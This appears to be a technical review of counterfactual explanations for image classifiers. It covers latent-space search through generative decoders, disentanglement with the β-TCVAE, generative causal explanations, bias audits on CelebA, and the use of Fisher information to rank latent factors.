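# Using latent-space directions to constrain counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

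## Counterfactual explanations and the search through a decoder

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an image altered so that the classifier gives it a different label. By comparing it with the original, a person can see a change that is enough to alter the label and learn something about what the classifier responds to. Many methods search for such images in the latent space of a generative model, where each point is a compact numerical description that a neural network can turn into an image. An unconstrained search often returns a change from which the user learns little, so researchers have since constrained the search by holding some directions in latent space fixed or by favouring others.

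Counterfactual explanations came to machine learning partly from law. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. The general form is that a model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had other values and everything else stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision differs, a notion from the philosophy of counterfactual statements.

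*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) introduces counterfactual explanations for images with the example of a classifier that estimates whether the person in a photograph is smiling. Suppose a man in sunglasses smiles at the camera and the classifier gives "smiling" a probability f of only 0.2. If f is 0.8 for the same face without sunglasses, the pair of images suggests that the sunglasses are a cause of the mistake. A broader grin might also raise f, but Rodríguez and colleagues call such a counterfactual trivial because it only exaggerates the attribute that the classifier is meant to detect.

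Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, a classifier may still depend on sunglasses when a counterfactual leaves the sunglasses on.

### Adversarial examples and heat maps

An adversarial example is an image altered too faintly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Formally, it is very close to a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues called one standard definition of it "a counterfactual by a different name" and warned that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for natural images.

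Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) show the difference in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, using a face from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The classifier labels the face "not blond". When they adjusted the pixels directly to raise the score for "blond", the classifier's confidence reached about 0.99, but the changes looked like unstructured noise. Their counterfactual reached the same confidence through changes that a viewer can recognise and name. In the smile example, the adversarial image would show the same man in the same sunglasses. It would reveal a real weakness of the classifier, but the user would learn nothing about the effect of sunglasses.

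A heat map, or saliency map, marks the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's output. It might highlight the man's eyes, but it does not show what would have to be there instead. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a data set in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a classifier can sort the shapes by size alone. A heat map cannot separate size from shape here because it can only highlight features already in the image. Counterfactuals would show larger squares and smaller circles.

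### Validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity

A valid counterfactual changes the classifier's decision as requested. With a threshold of 0.5, the face without sunglasses is valid if f rises to 0.8, but not if f rises only to 0.4.

Proximity means that the counterfactual stays close to the original. An image of the same man in the same pose and light meets this condition, but a photograph of another smiling man does not. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of an image rotated by ninety degrees, which differs from the original in only one respect but looks very unlike it. How close two images are also depends on the measure. Dombrowski and colleagues note that a slightly rotated handwritten digit can be far from the original pixel by pixel, even though it is nearly the same digit. They therefore measure distance along the data manifold, the thin curved surface on which real images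 lie within the space of all possible pixel combinations.

A plausible counterfactual looks like a real image of its kind, or has a high probability among such images. For example, a counterfactual that removes glasses from a face is plausible if it shows ordinary eyes, rather than a grey smear, where the lenses were. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this by requiring the probability p(x) of the altered input to exceed a chosen minimum γ.

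A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few attributes, such as only removing the sunglasses. If it also adds a hat and a beard, it is no longer sparse, and the user cannot tell which change mattered. Some papers count changed pixels instead, which can give the opposite result, because a change of lighting alters one attribute but nearly every pixel. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, object to sparsity penalties on images for this reason.

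An adversarial example does worryingly well by these standards. It is valid, stays close to the original in pixels, changes no visible attribute and looks like a real photograph. It fails only in being improbable, and a measurement in pixel space may not detect that. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the distances from originals, adversarial examples and counterfactuals to training images. The three groups were indistinguishable in pixel space, but the adversarial examples lay further away in the latent space of the generative model.

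### Autoencoders and their latent space

The simplest model with a latent space is the autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent vector z = E(x), and the decoder D turns this vector back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the average reconstruction error ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² small. Since z is much shorter than x, the networks cannot copy the image pixel by pixel and have to store its regularities. Goldwasser and Hooker, for instance, described 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with 64 latent numbers. Each coordinate of z is a latent factor. Ideally it controls one visible property, such as the width of a smile, but this training objective does not encourage that.

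Nor does it determine what the decoder draws for vectors that lie between or beyond the codes of the training images. The variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses this gap. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate, which together describe a small Gaussian cloud. Training draws z at random from the cloud q(z|x), decodes it, and minimises

reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) ).

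The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud departs from a fixed prior, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. It pulls the clouds towards the origin and makes them overlap. As a result, a random draw from the prior decodes to a new image, and neighbouring vectors tend to decode to similar images, which a step-by-step search needs.

Other generators can replace the decoder. For example, a generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN usually has no encoder, so the user has to find a photograph's latent vector by a separate procedure.

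Compression also loses information. In the earlier version of their paper, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) state that an autoencoder inverts exactly only if it is perfectly trained and its latent space has the same dimension as the data. When Goldwasser and Hooker reconstructed three CelebA faces with their GAN, the profile, the eyes and the hair changed before any search had begun. A fair comparison therefore sets the counterfactual against both the reconstruction D(z) and the photograph x.

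### The search, step by step

The search adds a perturbation ε to the latent vector and changes only ε, while the encoder, decoder and classifier stay fixed. For the man in sunglasses, with "smiling" as the target class, the search works as follows.

1. Encode the photograph, z = E(x), and set ε to zero.
2. Decode the candidate image x̃ = D(z + ε).
3. Pass x̃ to the classifier and read off f(x̃).
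4. Compute a loss L(ε), which is high when f(x̃) is far from the target or x̃ is far from x.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to ε and take a small step against it, ε ← ε − η∇L(ε), where η is the step size.
6. Return to step 2 until f(x̃) passes the chosen threshold, or give up after a fixed number of steps.

The loss of Rodríguez and colleagues, for one counterfactual and the target "smiling", comes to

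L(ε) = −log f(D(z + ε)) + λ ( ‖x − D(z + ε)‖₁ + γ‖ε‖₁ ).

The objective's first term measures the decision, falling from 1.61 to 0.22 as f rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The other terms add up the absolute changes in the pixels and in the latent factors. The sum over latent factors tends to make those changes sparse, with many exactly zero. The weights λ and γ (γ is not a probability here) set the trade-off between changing the decision and staying close to the original image.

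This weighted sum replaces a stricter problem, which Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write as minimising the distance d(x, x̃) subject to x̃ having the target label. The sum is easier to minimise, but no single value of λ suits every image. If λ is too large, the search stalls before the decision changes, and if it is too small, the image changes more than necessary.

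Goldwasser and Hooker drop the distance terms. They start at the encoded image and follow the gradient of f upward until f reaches 0.75, or downward until it reaches 0.25 if the original prediction was positive. Proximity then depends on the starting point and on stopping early. They ran this search on a CelebA smile classifier with 91% test accuracy. Of the six faces they show, three change obviously and three change so subtly that the difference is hard to see without close inspection. Six selected faces are weak evidence, but the subtle ones show how similar a counterfactual and an adversarial example can be.

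### What the decoder filters out

The case for searching in latent space rests on the chain rule. Changing ε affects the classifier only through the image, so

∇_ε f(D(z + ε)) = Jᵀ ∇_x̃ f(x̃),

where J is the decoder's Jacobian at z + ε, a matrix with one row for each pixel value and one column for each latent factor. Column j holds the change in the image when factor j grows slightly. The gradient for factor j is thus the overlap between that change and the pixel changes that would raise f.

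Searching through the decoder removes any part of the classifier's image gradient that is orthogonal to all the columns of the decoder's Jacobian. With 784 pixels and 64 latent factors, the columns span at most 64 independent directions, so the gradient's components in at least 720 others are lost. Most pixel noise lies in those lost directions. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that this noise arises because the classifier has learned only from images on the data manifold, which leaves its gradient ill-defined in directions that lead off the manifold.

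Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, illustrate their method with data on a parabola in the plane. Suppose an image has two pixels and the decoder is D(z) = (z, z²). At z = 1, the Jacobian J has one column, (1, 2). Suppose also that the classifier's gradient there is (3, 1), which is the sum of (1, 2), along the curve, and (2, −1), perpendicular to it. Then Jᵀ(3, 1) = 3 + 2 = 5, and the perpendicular part contributes nothing to this product. The latent search therefore increases z and stays on the parabola, while a search in pixels would follow (3, 1) off it.

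The decoder also favours some of the image directions it can produce over others. A small gradient step in latent space that raises f, with step size η, changes the image by roughly ηJJᵀ∇f. This weights each image direction by the square of the matching singular value of J, which is the factor by which the decoder stretches the corresponding latent direction. Directions with very small singular values therefore contribute almost nothing to the change. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) proved that for a smoothly invertible generator, gradient descent in latent space equals gradient descent on the data manifold, up to corrections of the order of the squared step size, and applied the result to proteins. An ordinary VAE does not guarantee the invertibility that the proof assumes.

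Searching through a decoder does not rule out adversarial changes. A classifier can also err on images that lie on the manifold, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports finding such adversarial examples by using generative models to approximate the manifold. A faint change of shading within the decoder's range could therefore flip the smile classifier's output without explaining it. The search can also reach regions of latent space far from the code of any real image. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) describes this as "falling off" the manifold, where the decoder has to extrapolate and produces unrealistic images. For this reason, some methods add a density term to the loss, including *Play Like Champions* (2026), which uses latent search to show how a losing position could become a winning one.

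### From Wachter to Latent-CF

Wachter and colleagues searched directly over the inputs, without a generative model, and used tabular data. Their objective adds the squared error between the model's output and the desired output to a distance that divides each variable's change by that variable's typical spread. For a model that predicts law students' grades from only three variables, the search gave race fractional and negative values, although the data coded it as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues avoided this by fixing race at each permitted value in turn.

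In 2018, Joshi and colleagues moved the search into the latent space of a VAE or GAN and called the results xGEMs, for manifold-guided exemplars. Their objective already has a decision term and a distance term. They used it to detect bias in two classifiers that separate black from blond hair. One was trained on all CelebA faces with black or blond hair, the other on a subset in which every black-haired person was male and every blond person female. A separate gender classifier served as the oracle, a stand-in for a human judge. Gender changed in 17% of the counterfactuals for the ordinary classifier and 43% for the biased one; among blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%. The method clearly detected the planted bias. The 17% is harder to interpret, because hair colour and gender may be correlated in CelebA itself, or the decoder may have changed both at once.

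REVISE (Joshi et al., 2019) takes gradient steps in latent space until the classifier's decision flips, then presents the result as advice to someone such as a borrower predicted to default. On credit data, it avoided the extreme change suggested by an earlier linear method, which raised one client's latest payment from 80 to 6,010. But REVISE also made an impossible suggestion, in which the most recent bill (about 2,060) exceeded the largest bill of the past six months (about 1,549). A learned model of the data makes such contradictions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

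*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) simplified the approach to a plain autoencoder and a loss on the decision alone. It turned handwritten fours into nines and nines into fours. Latent-CF changed 24% of the pixels and took 1.1 seconds, while plain gradient descent on pixels changed 78% and took 0.35 seconds. On a plausibility score that averages the probability of each pixel's brightness within the target class, Latent-CF reached 0.135, compared with 0.137 for the original images and 0.098 for gradient descent on pixels. A pixel method with five loss terms scored 0.133 and changed only 17% of the pixels, but took 15.4 seconds. The score treats each pixel separately, so a jumble of pixels with typical brightness could score as well as a well-formed nine. However, the pictures in the paper do show the top of the four closing into a loop.

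The same search now runs on much larger generators. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses a pretrained model that turns noise into an image through a sequence of latent states. It steers the whole sequence with the classifier's gradient, whereas the earlier methods adjusted a single latent vector.

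## How a generative decoder exposes the factors a classifier responds to

An image classifier f takes pixels as input, so the most direct question to ask about it is which pixels affect its output. Putting a decoder D in front of the classifier gives a new function, f(D(z)), whose inputs are the latent factors in z. A user can then test which factors matter by raising one, decoding the result and measuring how much the classifier's output changes.

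*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) uses handwritten threes and eights to illustrate the advantage of a generative decoder over a heat map. A heat map cannot separate loops from line thickness, just as it cannot separate size from shape in the earlier example of circles and squares. If one latent factor closes the loops of an 8 and another thickens the line, changing each in turn shows whether the classifier responds to loops or thickness.

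This only helps a person if the factor changes one recognisable property, and the same one in every image. The decoded image must also look real, since otherwise the classifier may be responding to a flaw in the decoder's output. The decoder must also be able to produce whatever features the classifier uses. If no value of z puts sunglasses on a face, f(D(z)) cannot be used to test how the classifier responds to sunglasses.

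### Disentanglement and the β-TCVAE

In a disentangled representation, each factor controls one property without changing the others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field has no agreed formal definition of disentanglement. The usual intuition is that changing one underlying property of the data should change one factor of the representation.

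An early method, the β-VAE, multiplies the Kullback–Leibler (KL) term of the VAE's loss by a number β greater than 1. This often gave cleaner factors, but it was unclear why. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the reason by splitting the KL term. Let q(z|n) be the Gaussian cloud that the encoder assigns to training image n, q(z) the average of all these clouds, and q(z_j) the distribution of factor j within that average. For a prior p(z) with independent coordinates, the KL term averaged over the training images is

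I(z; n) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

I(z; n) is the mutual information between the latent vector and the image, or how much information z carries about which image it came from. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how strongly the factors depend on one another and is zero only if they are statistically independent. For two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51. The final sum keeps each factor close to its prior.

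The β-VAE penalises all of this more heavily, including the information about the image that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE puts the extra weight on the total correlation alone and minimises

reconstruction error + I(z; n) + β · KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

Computing q(z) exactly would require a pass through the whole training set at every step. A small random batch usually leaves out the image that produced z, so it underestimates q(z). Chen and colleagues therefore keep that image in the batch and reweight the rest, which still leaves some bias in the estimate. Dropping the mutual-information term did not significantly change their results, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls that term's role in disentangling controversial.

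Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap to score models. For each known property of the data, they find the two factors that carry the most information about it, then divide the difference between those two amounts of information by the property's entropy. The average over properties is 1 if, for each property, one factor carries all the information and the others carry none. On synthetic shapes and synthetic 3D faces, the β-TCVAE had the highest median score of the methods compared, although about half of its training runs could still do poorly.

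On CelebA, the β-TCVAE found 15 recognisable attributes without labels, but several were not separate. Glasses shared a factor with moustaches, and smiles shared one with shadow. Moving the glasses factor to remove the smiling man's sunglasses could therefore also give him a moustache.

### Why "factor 7" may name nothing

Statistical independence does not single out one set of factors. Suppose that z₁ controls the width of a smile and z₂ controls hair colour, from dark to blond, and that both are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees gives

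u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new factors are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, because rotation doesn't change the distribution. A second decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies D produces the same images as D, equally often. The total correlation is zero in both cases, so a penalty on it cannot favour the original factors. But raising u₁ by 1 raises z₁ and z₂ by 0.71 each, so the smile widens and the hair turns blonder.

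The rotation also changes the explanation. Suppose the logit of a smile classifier is s = 2z₁, so that hair colour (z₂) has no effect. In the rotated factors, s = √2u₁ − √2u₂, so both factors appear to matter equally, each changing the logit by about 1.41 per unit in absolute value. A user who varied either factor would see hair colour change along with the output, and could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on it.

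Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that, for any latent vector with two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave its distribution unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. The distribution does not have to be a round cloud and can, for example, be uniform. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the original model from the transformed one, so a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help. Learning a disentangled representation therefore requires supervision or an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

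The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but real images may have structure that favours the right factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that disentanglement without supervision may therefore still be possible in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

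They also found no reliable way to recognise a good model without labels. When they chose the penalty strength on one data set and applied it to another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials. This tempers the β-TCVAE results, since Chen and colleagues chose β with the help of the mutual information gap, which requires the true factors.

They also found that a stronger penalty made random draws from the encoder's distributions less correlated, as intended, but made the means of those distributions more correlated for nearly all methods. Researchers usually take the mean as an image's latent vector, so a counterfactual search that starts there may work with entangled factors even when the training loss looks good. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether disentangling improves counterfactuals.

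### Generative causal explanations

The classifier's own output can supply some of the missing supervision. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the latent vector into K factors α, which should influence the classifier's decision Y, and L factors β, which should not. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above.) They train a decoder D(α, β) for a fixed classifier by maximising

I(α; Y) + λ · fidelity.

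The fidelity term measures how closely the distribution of decoded images matches that of real images. In the image experiments, it is the usual VAE objective. Without it, α could represent combinations of properties that never occur in the data.

The mutual information I(α; Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the decision from knowing α:

I(α; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y|α)],

where H is entropy. With two equally frequent classes, H(Y) is ln 2, or about 0.69. If α settles every decision, I(α; Y) is also 0.69, and if α has no bearing on the decision, it is 0. Mutual information normally measures association and says nothing about cause. Here the user sets α directly, independently of β, and α reaches Y only through the image. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that under these assumptions it equals a measure of causal influence called information flow. The causal claim concerns the classifier,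 and implies nothing about what causes what in the world.

At each training step, the method estimates I(α; Y) by sampling.

1. Draw a value of α from a standard Gaussian.
2. Draw many values of β, decode each pair and run the classifier on the images.
3. Average the class probabilities to get p(Y|α), and compute its entropy.
4. Repeat for many values of α, average the entropies and subtract the result from the entropy of the overall class probabilities.

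For the digits, each training step sampled 100 values of α and 25 values of β for each α, which gave 2,500 decoded images. The classifier has to provide gradients as well as probabilities because the training signal passes back through it to the decoder.

To choose K, L and λ, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first train with β factors only, adding more until fidelity stops improving. They then convert β factors into α factors one at a time, raising λ after each conversion until fidelity returns to about its earlier level. They stop when another α factor no longer increases the mutual information.

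In a mathematical analysis of the method with a linear decoder, normally distributed data and a classifier with a linear decision boundary, the best single α points along the classifier's gradient, and all β factors are perpendicular to it. For the classifier with s = 2z₁, α would therefore follow the smile axis and β would capture hair colour, which resolves the ambiguity in the two-factor example.

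The objective can separate the factors that matter to the classifier (α) from those that do not (β), but it does not resolve the ambiguity within either block. Rotating two α factors into each other leaves I(α; Y) and the distribution of images unchanged, and the same is true of the β factors. α₁ on its own may therefore still be a mixture of features. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say that they do not generally expect their factors to match meaningful features.

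#### Experiments with digits and clothes

In the first image experiment, the procedure explained a classifier that separates handwritten threes from eights with 99.6% accuracy. It selected one α factor and seven β factors. Varying α turned threes into eights and changed the classifier's output, while varying the β factors changed style, such as thickness and slant, but not the decision. The explanation of a classifier for ones, fours and nines used two α factors. Raising α₁ gradually closed the open top of a four into the loop of a nine and left the stem in place.

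A harder test used small pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, on which the classifier reached 95.2% accuracy. The procedure chose two α factors and four β factors. Information flow to the decision was large from α and small from β, but this is weak evidence because training had maximised almost the same quantity. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also encoded held-out images, replaced one factor at a time with a random value and decoded the results. Classifier accuracy fell considerably when they replaced an α factor, but hardly at all for a β factor.

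The value of I(α; Y) also limits how much of the classifier's behavior α can leave unexplained. For the clothes it reached 1.03, against a maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate that α alone would then predict at least 95% of the classifier's decisions. This figure applies to images from the decoder, which may not look realistic. When the researchers shrank the networks from 64 filters per layer to 8, α still changed the decision and β did not, but the images looked little like the training images.

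All these experiments used small greyscale images and classes that a person can already tell apart. The loop that turns a three into an eight is part of what defines an eight, so the digit explanation is close to a trivial counterfactual. None of the experiments included a deliberately added spurious cue to test whether α would capture it.

### Decoders trained with and without the classifier

A decoder trained without the classifier may lack the factor that the classifier uses. Suppose a small printed mark in the corner of some images covers 9 of 784 pixels. An autoencoder that leaves out the mark loses little reconstruction accuracy, so a short latent vector may not store it, even if the classifier depends on it entirely. No movement in latent space would add or remove the mark, so the user would see no sign that the classifier depends on it. Maximizing the mutual information I(α; Y) rewards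 a decoder for drawing such a mark because the mark changes the classifier's output.

A decoder trained with the classifier may inherit the classifier's biases. Suppose a smile classifier's logit is s = 2 × smile + 1 × make-up. In the linear case above, the single α factor points along the classifier's gradient, so one unit of α adds 0.89 units of smile and 0.45 of make-up. A user would see both change together and could not tell whether the classifier uses make-up or the decoder has failed to separate it from smiling. A well-disentangled decoder trained without the classifier would expose the bias by showing that one unit of smile raises the logit by 2 and one unit of make-up raises it by 1. The mutual-information term can also reward faint patterns that fool the classifier, as in an adversarial example, and only the fidelity term counteracts this.

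A decoder trained without the classifier can be used with many classifiers, so they can be compared along the same factors. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use a pretrained generator that need not have been trained on the classifier's data. This saves training, but if the two data sets differ, the generator is more likely to lack a factor the classifier responds to. They argue that directions found without labels may combine several attributes and be hard to name, so they train a small network to predict the latent shift for each labelled attribute. Other attributes still change along with the intended one. They consider this realistic because attributes go together in real faces, but the extra changes make it harder to tell which attribute affected the classifier's output.

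*The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (Haselhoff, Trelenberg et al., 2024) trains the classifier and decoder together. The classifier models each class as a Gaussian in latent space, and a simplifying assumption makes the boundary between two classes straight. The counterfactual can then be computed with a formula instead of a step-by-step search. These counterfactuals explain only the built-in classifier, so they do not help a user who has to audit an existing one. StylEx also couples the generator and classifier during training, but keeps the classifier separate.

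### Attribute directions as a test for bias

Human labels can also provide supervision, by naming directions in a decoder trained without the classifier. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used such labels to audit a smile classifier trained on CelebA. On real photographs, it misclassified 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without. It missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% on faces without. These rates suggest that make-up pushes the output towards "smiling", but faces with and without heavy make-up also differ in other ways. Denton and colleagues therefore wanted to change one attribute of the same face.

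They trained a GAN on CelebA with 128 latent factors, and an encoder to recover the latent vector z of a generated image. For each attribute a, they encoded 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The attribute direction d_a is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary. Adding a multiple of d_a to z should add the attribute, and subtracting it should remove it. Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA, so they put equal numbers of smiling faces in the two groups. Otherwise, the direction for make-up, for example, might also have widened the smile.

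They measured the effect as a score sensitivity,

S = E[ f(D(z + d_a)) − f(D(z)) ],

averaged over randomly generated faces. Positive and negative changes can cancel. If make-up raised f by 0.2 for half the faces and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, S would be zero. Denton and colleagues therefore also counted how often the decision flipped from "not smiling" to "smiling", and the reverse.

The classifier responded to several attributes that should be irrelevant to a smile. Moving along the directions for youth, blond hair, stubble or heavy make-up flipped some of its decisions, although the mouth looked nearly the same. The effect was larger for faces the classifier was undecided about (f between 0.3 and 0.7). Scores changed roughly in proportion to step length, so the effect of a small edit gave a fair indication of the effect of a larger one.

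Denton and colleagues point out that a large S has two possible explanations. The classifier may respond to the attribute, or the direction may also change something else that the classifier responds to. Their make-up direction often altered the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard. The results are good evidence that the classifier responds to something other than the mouth, but weaker evidence that it responds to make-up itself. Denton and colleagues relied on their own inspection of the images, but proposed a larger future study that would ask people which differences they see between the two images. They also warn against inferring causes from the latent space. If hair changes along with make-up, the GAN has learned only that the two go together.

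Later work tried to isolate attributes more strictly. *Gender Slopes* (2020) criticises the earlier approach for not separating out the sensitive attribute, and uses an encoder and decoder designed to edit a chosen facial attribute while keeping the others unchanged. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) objects that GAN factors do not correspond directly to known attributes, and adds an explicit causal model of how the attributes affect one another. Tests using this model showed that an attractiveness classifier trained on CelebA was biased with respect to pale skin but not to wearing a necklace. Such methods can test only labelled attributes, whereas α may reveal unnamed ones.

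## Measuring a factor's influence by sensitivity and Fisher information

A disentangled decoder can have a hundred or more latent factors, most of them unnamed. Rodríguez and colleagues used 128 in their face experiments. To decide which factors a counterfactual search may change, a user needs to know how strongly each one affects the classifier's output. Gradients provide an estimate with little computation, because one backward pass through the classifier and decoder gives the effect of a small change in every factor. But there are several ways to rank factors by their gradients, and they can give different results.

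### Gradient sensitivity

The classifier's sensitivity to factor j is the size of the derivative ∂s/∂zⱼ, where s is the logit for the decoded image D(z). These derivatives form the gradient g = ∇_z s. If the entry of g for mouth width is 2, widening the mouth by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.2.

The probability p = f(D(z)) has a gradient too. Since p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

∇_z p = p(1 − p) g.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0196 at p = 0.98, so the same logit gradient gives a probability gradient about 13 times smaller when the classifier is confident. This does not affect the ranking for a single image, because p(1 − p) multiplies every entry of g equally, but it does affect an average over many images, because each image is weighted by its own p(1 − p).

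Averages over images usually use squared derivatives, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel as they can in the score sensitivity of Denton and colleagues. However, a squared average does not show whether a factor raises or lowers the classifier's score.

### The Fisher information matrix

Rodríguez and colleagues rank factors with the Fisher information matrix, a standard tool of statistics that measures how strongly a probability distribution depends on its parameters. Here the distribution is the classifier's output y, and the parameters are the latent factors:

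F = E_i E_{z ~ q(z|xᵢ)} E_{y ~ p(y|z)} [ ∇_z ln p(y|z) ∇_z ln p(y|z)ᵀ ].

The outermost of the three averages is over the images xᵢ, the next is over latent vectors z drawn from the encoder's distribution for each image, and the innermost is over the possible outputs y, weighted by the probabilities the classifier assigns to them. Inside the brackets, a column of derivatives multiplies its transpose, which gives a matrix with one row and one column per factor.

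For a classifier with two classes, the innermost average has a simple form. The output is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the two log-probabilities have the gradients

∇ ln p = (1 − p) g and ∇ ln(1 − p) = −p g.

Weighting their outer products by p and 1 − p gives, for one latent vector,

F(z) = p(1 − p)² g gᵀ + (1 − p)p² g gᵀ = p(1 − p) g gᵀ.

The diagonal entry for factor j is therefore p(1 − p) times the squared sensitivity. For a single latent vector, the diagonal entries of F rank the factors in the same order as sensitivity does.

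The weight is p(1 − p) because y is drawn from the classifier's own predicted distribution. With the true labels instead, an image that the classifier wrongly assigned to class 1 with p = 0.98 would get a weight of p² ≈ 0.96 rather than 0.0196. Using true labels would therefore emphasise confident mistakes, which F nearly ignores.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive the same formula for the true class probabilities of the data, as part of a theory of why people and networks distinguish stimuli best near the border between two categories. They show that F(z) is large near the class boundary and small well inside a class. Its maximum can lie slightly off the boundary because the weight p(1 − p) peaks on the boundary, but the logit may be steeper a little to one side. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the logit is equally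 steep everywhere, so the maximum falls on the boundary.

### Fisher information as a change in the output

F also has a direct meaning in terms of the classifier's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the VAE loss uses to compare a latent cloud with the prior, can also compare the output distribution before and after a step ε in latent space. For a small step,

KL( p(y|z) ‖ p(y|z + ε) ) ≈ ½ εᵀF(z)ε.

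We can see why by expanding ln p(y|z + ε) in powers of ε and averaging over y. The first-order term disappears because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. In the second-order term, the second derivatives of the probabilities cancel for the same reason, and only the average outer product of the gradients of ln p(y|z) remains.

With two classes, the right-hand side is ½p(1 − p)(gᵀε)², where gᵀε is the predicted change in the logit. Suppose p = 0.5 and the logit gradient for mouth width is 2. Widening the mouth by 0.1 raises p to about 0.550. The exact divergence is 0.00499 and the approximation is 0.00500. Widening it by 1 raises p to 0.881. The exact divergence is then 0.434 and the approximation is 0.5, which is 15% too high.

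Because the formula is linear in F, averaging F over images gives the average divergence that the same small step would cause across them. Each diagonal entry therefore measures how much the output distribution changes, on average, when that factor alone moves slightly.

### One image supplies one direction

The matrix g gᵀ has rank one because all its columns are multiples of g. F(z) therefore contains only one latent direction that affects the output, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call the principal discriminant direction. With 128 factors, a small step along any of the 127 independent directions perpendicular to g leaves the probability unchanged to first order.

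*Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) and later work by some of the same researchers take the derivatives with respect to pixels instead of latent factors. The 2021 paper shows that, for any one image, the resulting matrix has a rank lower than the number of classes. A classifier of the ten handwritten digits therefore responds, to first order, to at most nine independent directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space.

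Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, used such a pixel matrix itself as an explanation. They measured it along the gradients of the class probabilities, so that each row and column corresponded to a class. For one handwritten 2, the entry for class 3 was large, and the entry linking 2 and 3 was negative. A small change could therefore raise the probability of a 3 and lower that of a 2, which fits the picture because its strokes could also be part of a 3. For a photograph of a dog with a green cloth around its neck, the matrix showed that a small change could easily make "cat" or "frog" more probable. Tron and colleagues suggest that the cloth explains "frog", but this is their interpretation of the picture, since the matrix identifies the classes and not the visible cause.

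Averaging over images can raise the rank, but if all their gradients are proportional, the rank stays at one. If each sample contributes a matrix of rank k, the sum has rank at most k times the number of samples, a limit that *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) applies to network weights. For a two-class classifier, k is at most 1, so a matrix for 128 factors needs at least 128 latent vectors with linearly independent gradients to reach full rank.

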